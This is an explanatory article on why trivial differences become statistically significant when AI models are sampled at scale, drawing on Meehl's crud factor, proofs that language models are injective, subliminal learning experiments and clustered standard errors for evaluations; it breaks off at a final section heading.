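# Trivial effects that become statistically significant when AI models are sampled at scale

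## Significance, sample size and the crud factor

To test whether a change affects an AI model's behavior, evaluators often run the model with and without the change, count how often a certain behavior occurs in each condition, and apply a significance test. The test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the change had no effect. This method was developed in sciences where every observation takes money and effort to collect. A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude can cheaply answer the same question thousands or millions of times, and with so many answers, a significance test detects differences far too small to matter.

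Psychologists ran into this problem decades ago, when they had questionnaires from tens of thousands of people. Almost every variable in those data sets correlated with almost every other, often weakly, and almost all of the correlations were statistically significant. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, called this tendency the crud factor.

### One comparison of two prompts

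Suppose a developer wants to know whether adding one sentence to a model's instructions changes how often the model agrees with a user's false claim. The developer collects 100 answers under the old instructions (prompt A) and 100 under the new ones (prompt B). The model agrees 45 times under A and 60 times under B.

The difference of 15 percentage points is an effect size in raw units. Psychologists often prefer a standardised scale such as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely single observations spread around their average). For a yes/no behaviour that occurs about half the time, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a difference of 15 points is a d of about 0.3.

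Another 200 answers would give a somewhat different figure, because the model's answers vary. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to this sampling variation alone. A single yes/no answer near 50% has a variance of 0.25, so the average of n answers has a variance of 0.25/n. The variances of the two averages add, so the standard error of their difference is √(0.5/n), or 7.1 percentage points for 100 answers per prompt.

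The test statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, here 15/7.1, or about 2.1. The developer uses it to calculate the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the tested hypothesis were true. That hypothesis is nearly always the zero-difference hypothesis, which states that A and B do not differ at all. If it were true, a statistic of 2.1 or more in either direction would occur about 3.4% of the time, so p = 0.034. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

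Statistical power is the probability that a test is significant when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. At the 5% threshold, this requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 reach the threshold and another 0.84 put four in five estimates beyond it. The third column below shows the smallest difference the developer can detect with 80% power, 2.8 × √(0.5/n). In the last column, the observed difference stays at one percentage point and only the number of answers grows.

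| Answers per prompt | Standard error of the difference | Difference detectable with 80% power | p-value for an observed difference of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 20 points | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 6.3 points | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 points | 2.0 points | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.22 points | 0.63 points | 0.000008 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 points | 0.20 points | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

A hundred times as many answers make the test ten times as sensitive. (The arithmetic assumes independent answers and a baseline near 50%, and it concerns these two prompts only.)

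Ronald Fisher popularised the p-value as a rough guide to which results deserved further work. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson introduced power as part of a decision procedure modelled on industrial quality control, in which the user specifies beforehand how large a deviation the test has to catch. *When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* (Szucs and Ioannidis, 2017) describes current practice as a merger of the two approaches that has mostly lost this last requirement. Researchers test against zero and never say what size of difference they were looking for. This omission does limited harm with 100 answers per prompt, since only a large difference is likely to reach significance. But when there are a million answers, the developer has no way to separate a large difference from a negligible one.

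### Why any non-zero difference ends up significant

The last column of the table follows from a short derivation in Shalizi's (2015) *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative*. The test statistic is the estimated average divided by σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation. For large n, it equals √n × μ/σ, where μ is the true average, plus a random error that does not grow with n. Unless μ is exactly zero, the first term grows without limit, and the p-value shrinks towards zero exponentially fast, at a rate of μ²/2σ² per observation. If the true difference between the two prompts is one point, the p-value eventually falls by a factor of about 2.7 with every further 10,000 answers per prompt.

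A more sophisticated test does not prevent this. Shalizi shows that trivial effects will eventually become significant under any test whose false alarms become rarer and whose power approaches 100% as data accumulate, and nobody would want a test without those properties. The test is working correctly, since it checks only whether the difference is exactly zero, and with enough data it detects any nonzero difference, however small.

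A p-value therefore depends on how large the difference is, how variable the measurements are and how many of them there are. The developer's 15-point difference on 100 answers per prompt gives p = 0.034, and so does a difference of 0.15 points on a million answers per prompt. The confidence interval distinguishes the two results. It is the range of true values compatible with the data, roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. In the small study it runs from about 1 to 29 points, so the developer knows little beyond the direction of the difference. In the large one it runs from 0.01 to 0.29 points, so the developer knows that the difference is tiny. Shalizi advises always giving the interval along with the p-value, and never reading a p-value as a measure of importance.

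William Hays gives a similar example in a passage from his statistics textbook, which Gwern Branwen reprints in the online anthology *Everything Is Correlated*. Two groups of 1,000 children learn to read by different methods and then score 147.21 and 147.64 on average. With a standard error of 0.145, the test statistic is close to 3 and the difference is clearly significant. Yet the reading method barely helps predict a child's score, since about 45% of the children in the better group score below the worse group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

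Trivial effects can reach significance in physics too. Szucs and Ioannidis recount how Carver ran a standard analysis of variance on Michelson and Morley's measurements of the speed of light, from the experiment famous for finding no difference between directions. Carver found a difference at p < 0.001, but it accounted for only half a percent of the variation in the data. Physicists did not abandon relativity because of this result, and the sensible interpretation is that the test detected a slight imperfection in the apparatus.

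### Where the crud factor came from

If a true difference is not exactly zero, enough data will make it significant. In data about people, true differences and correlations are hardly ever exactly zero, and the evidence for this built up over several decades.

In 1938 the statistician Joseph Berkson noted that the chi-square test, which measures how far a set of counts departs from what a hypothesis predicts, gave small p-values when samples were large. He suggested that the test would reject the fit of a normal (bell-shaped) curve to some 200,000 real observations of any physical quantity, because no real quantity follows the curve exactly. Berkson wrote that a test whose result is known beforehand "is no test at all". Since statisticians agree that a large sample is better than a small one, there seemed to be no point in running the test on a small sample either.

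Psychologists then found the same thing with people. In 1960 Jum Nunnally reported that nearly all his correlations in a public opinion study of 700 people were significant, including some that made little sense. In 1966 David Bakan described a battery of tests taken by about 60,000 people across the United States. He divided the people by arbitrary criteria: east or west of the Mississippi, Maine against the rest of the country, North against South. Every comparison was significant, though some of the differences were quite small.

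*Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (Meehl, 1967) explains why we should expect almost any two groups to differ at least slightly. A person's score on any task depends on many causes. Two groups would have exactly the same average only if each cause had the same average in both groups, or if the differences cancelled out perfectly. Meehl's example compares how quickly schoolchildren name colours with a seemingly unrelated variable, their fathers' religion. Religion is associated with social class, which is associated with vocabulary and the wish to please teachers. A child from a more liturgical church may also have paid more attention to colours. Even weak links like these make the group averages differ unless their effects cancel exactly.

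Meehl's colleague David Lykken (1968), in *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research*, called the average relation between supposedly unrelated variables "a kind of ambient noise level characteristic of the domain". He wanted someone to measure it so that it could serve as a Plimsoll mark, the line on a ship's hull that shows how low the ship may safely sit. Researchers could then check whether a predicted correlation was larger than the ones that turn up anyway. He guessed that the average correlation was about 0.20, though any such figure depends on the domain.

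The best-known evidence comes from Meehl's *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), which defines the crud factor as "everything correlates to some extent with everything else". Meehl and Lykken analyzed a 1966 questionnaire of 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors, covering family, school, hobbies, religion and career plans. They first cross-tabulated 15 variables, and all 105 pairs were significantly related. Splitting the hobbies and school clubs into separate items gave 45 variables and 990 pairs, of which 92% were significant and more than 78% had p-values below one in a million. The typical variable was significantly related to 41 of the 44 others. For example, 83% of Baptists enjoyed dancing, against 68% of Lutherans. Even the branches of the Lutheran church differed, with 5.9% of children from the Wisconsin Synod having no siblings, against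 3.4% from the Missouri Synod.

Significant correlations are also common in published research, though less so than in the Minnesota data. In 2006, William Starbuck reported on 14,897 correlations that he and a colleague, Webster, had gathered from three journals of management and applied psychology. A randomly chosen pair of variables had about a two-in-three chance of being significantly correlated, though the researchers had expected many of the pairs to be related. Sample size probably explains part of the gap between this figure and Minnesota's 92%. With 200 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.14 to be significant, while with 57,000 people 0.008 is enough.

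These effects are real, so calling them false positives would be a mistake. A false positive, or Type I error, occurs when the true difference is zero but the sample shows a significant one. Chance produces false positives at a known rate. If all 990 Minnesota pairs had been unrelated, the expected number with p below one in a million would have been about 0.001, but there were more than 770. Meehl writes that the Minnesota relations "are not, I repeat, Type I errors. They are facts about the world". Davey Smith and colleagues did a similar count in 2007 for 96 characteristics of 4,286 British women. They found 2,447 significant pairs out of 4,560, where chance alone should have given 228.

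The usual protections against false positives don't work against crud. Repeating a study with more subjects tends to eliminate false positives, but crud correlations reappear with smaller p-values. Researchers who run many tests often divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). For 990 tests, the threshold becomes about 0.00005, and more than three quarters of the Minnesota pairs pass it easily.

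Stanley Mulaik and colleagues objected in 1997 that the Minnesota result should surprise nobody, because answers given by the same people to different questions are bound to depend on one another. They also noted that if the crud factor is real, psychologists know about it only because significance tests on huge samples detected it, which makes it an odd reason to call such tests useless. Both points seem fair. They leave the correlations standing but limit the claim to an empirical generalisation about certain kinds of data. Meehl also confined his argument to correlational research, in which investigators observe people without intervening, and did not endorse Lykken's stronger view that it holds for experiments as well.

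### Theories that predict only a direction

Most psychologists want to test a theory, not just show that two things are related. If the theory predicts that one group will score higher than another, they count a significant difference in that direction as support. Meehl and Lykken both saw that the crud factor makes this support very weak.

Suppose a theory predicts the direction of a difference between two groups, but the theory is false and has nothing to do with the variables. The true difference is still not zero, so the prediction gets the direction right about half the time. The chance of "confirming" the theory is therefore roughly half the power of the test. As the sample grows, the power approaches 100% and this chance approaches 50%. The 5% that most readers of a significant result have in mind applies only if the true difference is zero when the theory is false.

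Even with only 100 subjects and an ambient correlation of 0.20, Lykken puts the chance that a false theory's prediction is confirmed at about one in four. Meehl's 1990 paper works through a hypothetical case with a correlation of 0.30. Researchers pick a theory and a pair of variables at random, and pretend that the theory predicts a positive relation between the variables. They split the subjects at the midpoint of the first variable. The upper and lower halves then differ by 1.6 standard deviations on that variable, and so by 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48 standard deviations on the second. With 37 people per group, which Meehl found to be typical when he leafed through some journals, the power is about 0.64. Since the random prediction has the right direction half the time, a theory with no truth in it succeeds with probability 0.32, or about one time in three.

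Niels Waller tried this in 2004 with 81,485 people's answers to a long personality questionnaire. A computer picked items at random and, for each one, randomly chose a direction for the difference between men and women. The difference was significant in the chosen direction for 46% of the hypotheses, and for many items it was 50 to 100 times its standard error.

With very high power, a true theory that really implies the predicted direction will pass a directional test nearly every time, and an irrelevant one will pass half the time, so a pass at best doubles the odds in the theory's favour. That matters if the theory was already plausible, but an improbable theory remains improbable. Lykken asked 20 colleagues, most of them clinicians, about a published theory that linked seeing frogs in inkblots to an unconscious belief about birth, and through that to eating disorders. Their median estimate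 of the probability that it was true was 1%. He then told them that the study had found eating disorders in 19 of 31 patients who saw frogs and in only 5 of 31 who did not, a highly significant result. The median stayed at 1%. Lykken thought the remedy was to test several separate predictions from the same theory, since an irrelevant theory would get five independent ones right only about 3% of the time, but he conceded that predictions from one theory are seldom fully independent.

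Meehl's 1967 paper contrasts theory testing in psychology and physics. A physical theory predicts a number, so better instruments and more observations make its test harder to pass. A psychological theory that predicts only "more" or "less" is tested against zero, so the same improvements make its test easier to pass. Meehl states this point in italics in the first paragraph, but the statistician Andrew Gelman admitted in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) that he had never taken it in, despite having read the paper many times. Gelman wants researchers to build models they expect to improve as data come in, rather than reject zero-difference hypotheses that nobody believed. He does not think psychologists should invent physics-like laws, because people are too complicated for them.

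### Scarce subjects and cheap answers

For most of its history, psychology's small samples gave it some rough protection from this problem. Szucs and Ioannidis describe statistical power in psychology and many biomedical fields as notoriously low, with little improvement in fifty years. With 37 people per group, which Meehl treated as typical, a study of a yes/no behaviour near 50% has 80% power only for differences of about 33 percentage points or more. Such a study misses most of the crud, but also many differences that matter.

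An AI developer can copy a model, return it to the same starting state after each conversation, and ask again with one word changed. A psychologist can't do this with a person, who would remember the first time. This helps alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, because researchers can measure a small change in behaviour precisely and repeat the measurement as often as they can afford. But at a million answers per prompt, a significance test will usually detect a difference of 0.2 points, and a developer will learn very little from that result without some view on whether 0.2 points matters.

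## Whether two prompts can ever have exactly the same effect

The Minnesota students differed in social class, religion and much else before they received a questionnaire, and those differences kept the correlations away from zero. By contrast, an evaluator who compares two prompts is running an experiment, because the same model answers both and only the prompt changes. Psychologists disagreed about whether the crud factor applies to experiments.

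### The dispute over randomised experiments

*Crud (Re)Defined* (Orben and Lakens, 2020) traces the history of the disagreement. Lykken believed that even a treatment given to randomly chosen people would have some effect on almost anything a psychologist might measure. In 1967 Meehl thought so too, reasoning that everything in the brain is connected with everything else.

Random assignment removes the usual source of crud. If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, neither group is systematically richer, more religious or more eager to please teachers. Only the treatment can then produce a true difference, and only if it can affect the outcome at all. Meehl conceded in the same 1967 paper that his problem was probably worse for naturally occurring groups than for true experiments.

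By 1990 Meehl had narrowed the claim to correlational research and to experiments whose conclusion depends on how the treatment interacts with a trait the subjects already have. In his example, a researcher makes some students anxious by telling them, falsely, that they failed an exam, and then checks whether introverts and extraverts differ in how much they want company. The researcher controls who gets the bad news but not who is introverted, and introversion may be correlated with school grades. An excellent student may disbelieve the news or get angry about it, while a weak student may be used to failing. Introverts and extraverts could therefore react differently for reasons unrelated to the theory.

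AI evaluators often use this design too. Suppose a developer asks whether a safety instruction works less well on medical questions than on legal ones. The developer controls the instruction, but medical and legal questions also differ in length, vocabulary and difficulty, so the instruction's effect will almost certainly differ at least slightly between them. Comparing two companies' models is even closer to comparing Baptists with Lutherans, since the models differ in nearly every way. Meehl's 1990 argument doesn't apply to a plain comparison of two prompts on one model, so we need something like his 1967 argument instead. That argument rested on an informal judgement about brains, but something similar has been proved for language models.

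### A proof that different prompts leave different traces

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each list using the lists of earlier tokens. The last token's list after the final layer is called the final hidden state, and it alone determines the probability of each possible next token.

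Some of these operations lose information. A common normalisation step subtracts the average from a list, for example, so two lists that differ only by a constant come out the same. It was therefore natural to assume that two prompts could end in the same hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens. (A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Two inputs with the same output are a collision.)

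They consider the squared distance between the final hidden states of two different prompts, s and s′, h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², where r is the final hidden state and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The prompts collide for any θ where h(θ) = 0.

The main step is to show that h is real-analytic, which means that around every point it equals a convergent power series. Transformers consist of polynomials, exponentials and other functions with this property, and combining them preserves it. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on paper has no area.

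One choice of parameters that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off the rest of the network, so that the final state depends only on that token and its position. If they first differ earlier, one part of the network can copy the mismatched token to the end. The parameters that produce collisions therefore form a set of measure zero, and starting parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing in it. This holds for all pairs of prompts up to a given length at once, because there are finitely many such prompts.

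Nikolaou and colleagues show that gradient descent has zero probability of moving the parameters into that set, so the probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of training steps, whichever batches of data the developer uses. Each step shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error. The step is also a real-analytic function and, outside another set of measure zero, can be locally reversed, so it can stretch or bend a region of parameters but can't flatten it to zero volume. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, while developers usually train large models with variants such as Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter.

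A collision is possible even though its probability is zero, because anyone can create one by hand by giving two tokens exactly the same starting numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also looked for collisions in real models. They compared the final states of all 5 billion pairs of 100,000 texts taken from Wikipedia, other web pages and computer code. They counted two states as the same if they were less than a millionth apart, and found no such pair. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

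They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. They also found none after rounding the models' parameters to 8 or 4 bits, which the theorem does not cover. The closest pairs they inspected were mostly near-identical pieces of code, where one had an extra blank line or two at the end, and even those blank lines changed the model's internal state.

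### From hidden states to answers

An evaluator sees only the model's answers, not its hidden states. In its last step, the model normalises the hidden state again, computes a score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. This step could also lose information, because softmax gives the same probabilities if every score rises by the same amount.

In an appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extend the theorem to these probabilities. The output probabilities are also a real-analytic function of the parameters, so the proof again needs only one choice of parameters for which the two prompts produce different probabilities. They choose the final scoring weights so that one token gets the highest score after the first prompt and a different token does after the second. The argument about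 training is unchanged. They call this a proof sketch and say the result follows immediately from the earlier work. Like the original theorem, it assumes random starting parameters from a continuous distribution, finitely many steps of gradient descent, smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic.

If the probabilities of the first token differ, so do the probabilities of complete answers. Someone with unlimited samples from the model's full distribution could therefore always tell two prompts apart. This claim is analogous to Meehl's remark about the brain, and in theory it is much better supported.

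### How an exact zero can still occur

Two prompts can produce different distributions of answers but the same average score, which is what evaluators usually compare. Suppose a model answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% under prompt A, and 50%, 20% and 30% under prompt B. If the evaluator counts only "yes", the true difference in average score is exactly zero.

Such a tie would be a coincidence. If answers have a maximum length, the average score is a finite sum of products of the model's probabilities, so it is also real-analytic in the model's parameters. The same argument should then show that exact ties occur only for a set of parameters of measure zero, as long as some choice of parameters gives the two prompts different averages. Neither paper takes this step, but it suggests that exact ties are rare when the evaluator samples from the full distribution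 and the score depends on what the model writes.

Many evaluations don't sample from the full distribution. Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the most probable token, so a change in the probabilities affects the output only if it changes which token is most probable. Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog. The hidden states all differed, but the predicted next word was always "dog". A greedy evaluation of that word would find no difference between any two of these passages, however often the evaluator repeated it.

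Truncated sampling has a similar effect. A top-p setting of 0.8 keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities sum to at least 80%. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" is 92% under prompt A and 97% under prompt B. Top-p sampling discards "no" in both cases, so the model always says "yes" and a real difference of 5 points disappears. But if the probabilities are 79% and 81%, top-p sampling keeps "no" under A and discards it under B, so a difference of 2 points grows to 21. Truncation removes many small differences and enlarges a few. A test with thousands of varied questions will probably include some near the cut-off, so a difference of exactly zero is much more likely in a short test than in a long one.

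Coarse scoring also hides differences between prompts. If a grader records only whether an answer contains instructions for building a weapon, and the model gives none during the test, both prompts score zero even if the refusals are worded differently. When the model samples from its full distribution, the true probabilities of giving instructions may still differ, say one in a trillion against two in a trillion, but that difference is too small for any evaluator to measure.

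Finally, the theorem concerns exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. A computer will usually store two probabilities that differ only in the thirtieth decimal place as the same number. This is why Nikolaou and colleagues used a tolerance in their experiments instead of checking for exact equality.

The more important limitation is that the theorem sets no minimum size for a difference. By the formula for 80% power in the previous section, a developer would need about 390 million answers per prompt to detect a difference of 0.01 percentage points, and about 4 trillion to detect one of 0.0001 points. So even with a million answers, many pairs of prompts that truly differ could show no significant difference. The Minnesota correlations, by contrast, were large enough to detect.

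So the theorem is no reason to dismiss a particular small effect as crud, because the size of the irrelevant effects is an empirical question. Orben and Lakens complain that psychologists use the crud factor as a convenient excuse to disregard results they don't like, without understanding what it is or whether anyone can estimate it. An evaluator who dismissed an unwelcome result because "every prompt has some effect" would be making the same mistake.

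### A love of cats in lists of numbers

Some apparently unrelated text has substantial effects. The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. In the usual setup, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They remove incorrectly formatted replies and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student can then name cats more often than it did before training, although its training data contained only numbers.

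This involves two separate effects. In the teacher, a sentence about cats changes which numbers the model writes. Hu and colleagues measured this in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for four animals by computing the model's average loss on number lists it had generated under the animal prompt. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The average loss was 0.410 with the animal prompt and 0.516 with the model's default prompt.

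If this is the usual average per token, each token was typically about 11% more probable under the animal prompt. Over 30 tokens, that compounds to a factor of about 24. A person sees only numbers, but a program with access to the model's probabilities could often guess from a single list whether the cat prompt was used.

Hu and colleagues tried to recover the prompt from the lists of numbers alone. Their extension of the theorem implies that no other prompt would predict an unlimited supply of such lists as well as the original. Their method, SALVE, searches for the prompt that best predicts the data. It first adjusts a block of numbers that stands in for the prompt, then asks the model to put that block into words and keeps the sentences that fit best. The recovered prompts named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, even though the researchers had generated the lists with top-p sampling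 at 0.8, which violates the assumptions of their proof.

In the student, the effect goes in the opposite direction, from numbers to a preference for an animal, and is less dependable. Some models don't show it, and it appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. It also results from training on 10,000 examples, which changes the student's parameters, so it doesn't show that a list of numbers in a prompt would make a model prefer cats.

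When Hu and colleagues added a short string of random tokens or emojis to the student model's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the student picked up the animal preference more strongly. Some models that had shown no subliminal learning now did. Hu and colleagues tried this because they suspected that training could act on the extra tokens much as it would on a learned prompt. Someone without that theory would have dismissed the change as meaningless, so we can't tell how large an effect text will have by judging whether it looks relevant.

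### When zero is a sensible hypothesis

If an evaluator samples from the full distribution under two different prompts, and the score depends on the text of the answers, the hypothesis of zero difference is almost certainly false, so rejecting it adds very little. A significant result does usually mean that the sample was large enough to show which prompt scores higher, which can be useful. A non-significant result means that the sample was too small to settle the direction, and is not evidence that the prompts are equivalent.

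In a few cases, the true difference could be exactly zero because of how the system works. The clearest case is comparing a model with an identical copy of itself, using the same prompts and settings. Software companies call this an A/A test and use it to check their measurement systems. If the answers are independent and nothing else differs, about 5 in 100 such comparisons should be significant at the 5% threshold. If many more are, the evaluator may have treated related answers as independent, or the grader may have changed between the two runs. The software and hardware must also be identical, since rounding can depend on the machine and on how the provider groups requests.

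An effect of exactly zero is also plausible when a change never reaches the model. If a website strips blank spaces from the end of a message, the model receives the same prompt whether or not the user typed them. A programmer who rewrites the code around a model may intend to leave every answer unchanged, and a customer may want to know whether the provider has quietly replaced the model. In these cases, even a tiny difference is informative if it is statistically significant, because it shows that something changed when nothing should have.

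The same applies to information that the model shouldn't have. Suppose an evaluator tosses a coin before each conversation and keeps the result secret. The model's answers should be unrelated to the coin, and any reliable correlation would point to a leak. Even then, whether the correlation is exactly zero depends on the quality of the experiment. *Everything Is Correlated* reprints a passage from 1950 in which the statistician I. J. Good observes that no die is perfectly symmetrical. He adds that there may likewise be no way to design an experiment on extrasensory perception in which the chance of a correct guess is exactly one half.

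## Choosing what to sample: more answers or more prompts

In the opening example, a developer added one sentence to a model's instructions and counted how often the model agreed with a user's false claim. Suppose every conversation used the same false claim, that Napoleon was unusually short. With a million answers under each version of the instructions, the developer would know the sentence's effect on agreement with that claim to within about 0.14 percentage points, but almost nothing about its effect on agreement with any other false claim.

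The developer presumably cares about false claims in general. The new sentence might make the model agree more often with the false claim about Napoleon but less often with another, such as that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. To find out the sentence's average effect, the developer has to draw a sample of false claims. The sampling unit, which is the thing drawn independently from the population of interest, is then the prompt (here, a user's message containing a false claim) rather than the single answer.

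### Two sources of variation

Answers to one prompt vary because the model picks its words partly at random. The effect of the new sentence also varies from prompt to prompt, because the prompts are about different things. If the developer puts the same prompts to the model under both versions of the instructions, the squared standard error of the average effect is

SE² = τ²/J + σ²/(J × K)

J is the number of prompts and K is the number of answers to each prompt in each condition, so J × K is the number of answers per condition. τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effect across prompts. σ², the answer variance, is the variance of the difference between one answer under the new instructions and one under the old. For a yes/no behaviour that occurs about half the time, σ² is about 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

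The effect that the developer observes on one prompt is the true effect plus an error from having only K answers per condition. The true effects have variance τ² and the errors have variance σ²/K. The two are independent, so their variances add. Averaging over J independent prompts divides this sum by J, which gives the formula.

Drawing more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term. The first stays at τ²/J, so with a single prompt the standard error cannot fall below τ.

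### A million answers to fifty prompts

Suppose the developer writes 50 prompts and collects 10,000 answers per prompt in each condition, a million in all. The model agrees about half the time under the old instructions. The new sentence raises agreement by 1 percentage point on average, but the true effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, the sentence lowers agreement on about 42% of prompts.

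If a developer treats every answer as independent, the sample size is 500,000 per condition. The standard error is then √(0.5/500,000), or 0.1 percentage points, the z statistic is 10, and the p-value is about 10⁻²³.

The correct calculation accounts for variation between prompts. In squared percentage points, the first term is 25/50 = 0.5 and the second is 5,000/500,000 = 0.01. The standard error is √0.51, or about 0.71 points, so z is about 1.4 and p is about 0.16. The developer can't yet tell whether the sentence raises or lowers agreement on false claims in general. Even infinitely many answers to the same 50 prompts would only reduce the standard error from 0.714 to 0.707 points.

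The developer can calculate the standard error without knowing τ or σ. They find the difference between the two conditions for each prompt, then divide the standard deviation of those 50 differences by √50. This works because the differences already include both kinds of variation.

The next table keeps the total at a million answers and spreads them over different numbers of prompts.

| Prompts | Answers per prompt in each condition | Standard error | z for an average effect of 1 point |
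|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 5.0 points | 0.2 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.71 points | 1.4 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.24 points | 4.1 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.12 points | 8.2 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 0.10 points | 9.8 |

The naive standard error of 0.1 points is about right only in the last row, where the developer has tens of thousands of prompts.

This error differs from the crud factor. Even if the average effect over all false claims were exactly zero, with the same variation between prompts, the naive test would still be significant about 78% of the time, because the average over any particular 50 prompts is hardly ever zero. Such a result is true of those 50 prompts, but it is an ordinary false positive about false claims in general. Unlike the Minnesota correlations, it could easily vanish or change sign in a new sample of prompts.

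Trivial effects can still become statistically significant when the analysis counts the right units. With about 20,000 prompts and plenty of answers to each, the developer would have 80% power to detect an average effect of 0.1 points.

### When the prompts are the whole population

Sometimes an evaluator only wants to know how a model performs on a fixed list of questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates "benchmark accuracy", a model's accuracy on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the first term of the formula drops out, and sampling more answers brings the standard error toward zero.

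*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two cases where the fixed list of questions is the right target: a driving theory test whose questions are public, and famous unsolved problems, where a solution matters in itself. Safety evaluations are seldom like this. A developer who tests 50 requests for help with a cyberattack is worried about the requests attackers will actually send, which will be worded differently.

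The formula applies only to prompts like the ones in the sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population", but evaluators usually write their prompts or ask a model to write them, rather than drawing them at random. If all 50 of the developer's prompts are about history, the standard error does not apply to false medical claims.

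### Clusters, pairs and repeated answers

Prompts can also be related to one another. Many reading tests ask several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which economists and other social scientists developed for this problem:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the sum is close to zero.

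Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, making the test about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates 250 maths problems into ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. An evaluator therefore can't guess the correction from the number of clusters alone.

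Reworded versions of one prompt are a cluster too. If the developer writes 20 paraphrases of each of the 50 false claims, there are 1,000 prompts but still 50 claims. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, to estimate uncertainty. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true standard errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

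Miller also recommends a paired comparison, which uses the same questions for both models or conditions and analyses the difference on each question. Pairing helps because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, and this shared difficulty cancels in the difference. If two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference.

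Pairing can help much more when the two conditions use the same model. Suppose agreement with false claims varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the developer used 50 prompts for the old instructions and 50 different ones for the new, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, compared with 0.71 in the paired design. Pairing removes the variation in how tempting the claims are and leaves only the variation in the new sentence's effect.

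Miller illustrates pairing with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores 3.1 points higher in coding and 2.7 points higher in multilingual maths, and Galleon scores 2.5 points higher on a third test. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, although a reader who counted wins would choose Dreadnought. The paired standard error is 0.7 points on Galleon's test, compared with 2.1 points in coding and 1.7 points in multilingual maths, which are smaller tests.

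Drawing several answers to each question helps too. If yes/no questions range evenly from impossible to trivial for a model, drawing two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of its average score by a third, and drawing four reduces it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises evaluators to average the scores on each question first, then calculate the standard error from those averages. The developer got a z of 10 by wrongly pooling all the answers as if they were independent. When a model answers a question with a single token, an evaluator can use the token's probability instead of sampling, which removes the answer variance.

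Some evaluators instead lower the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable words. Miller warns against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. At temperature zero, the model always gets right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always gets wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. In the example of evenly spread questions, the variance between answers to the same question disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Only adding questions can reduce the effect of that variance on the average score.

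### How the two sources compare in real tests

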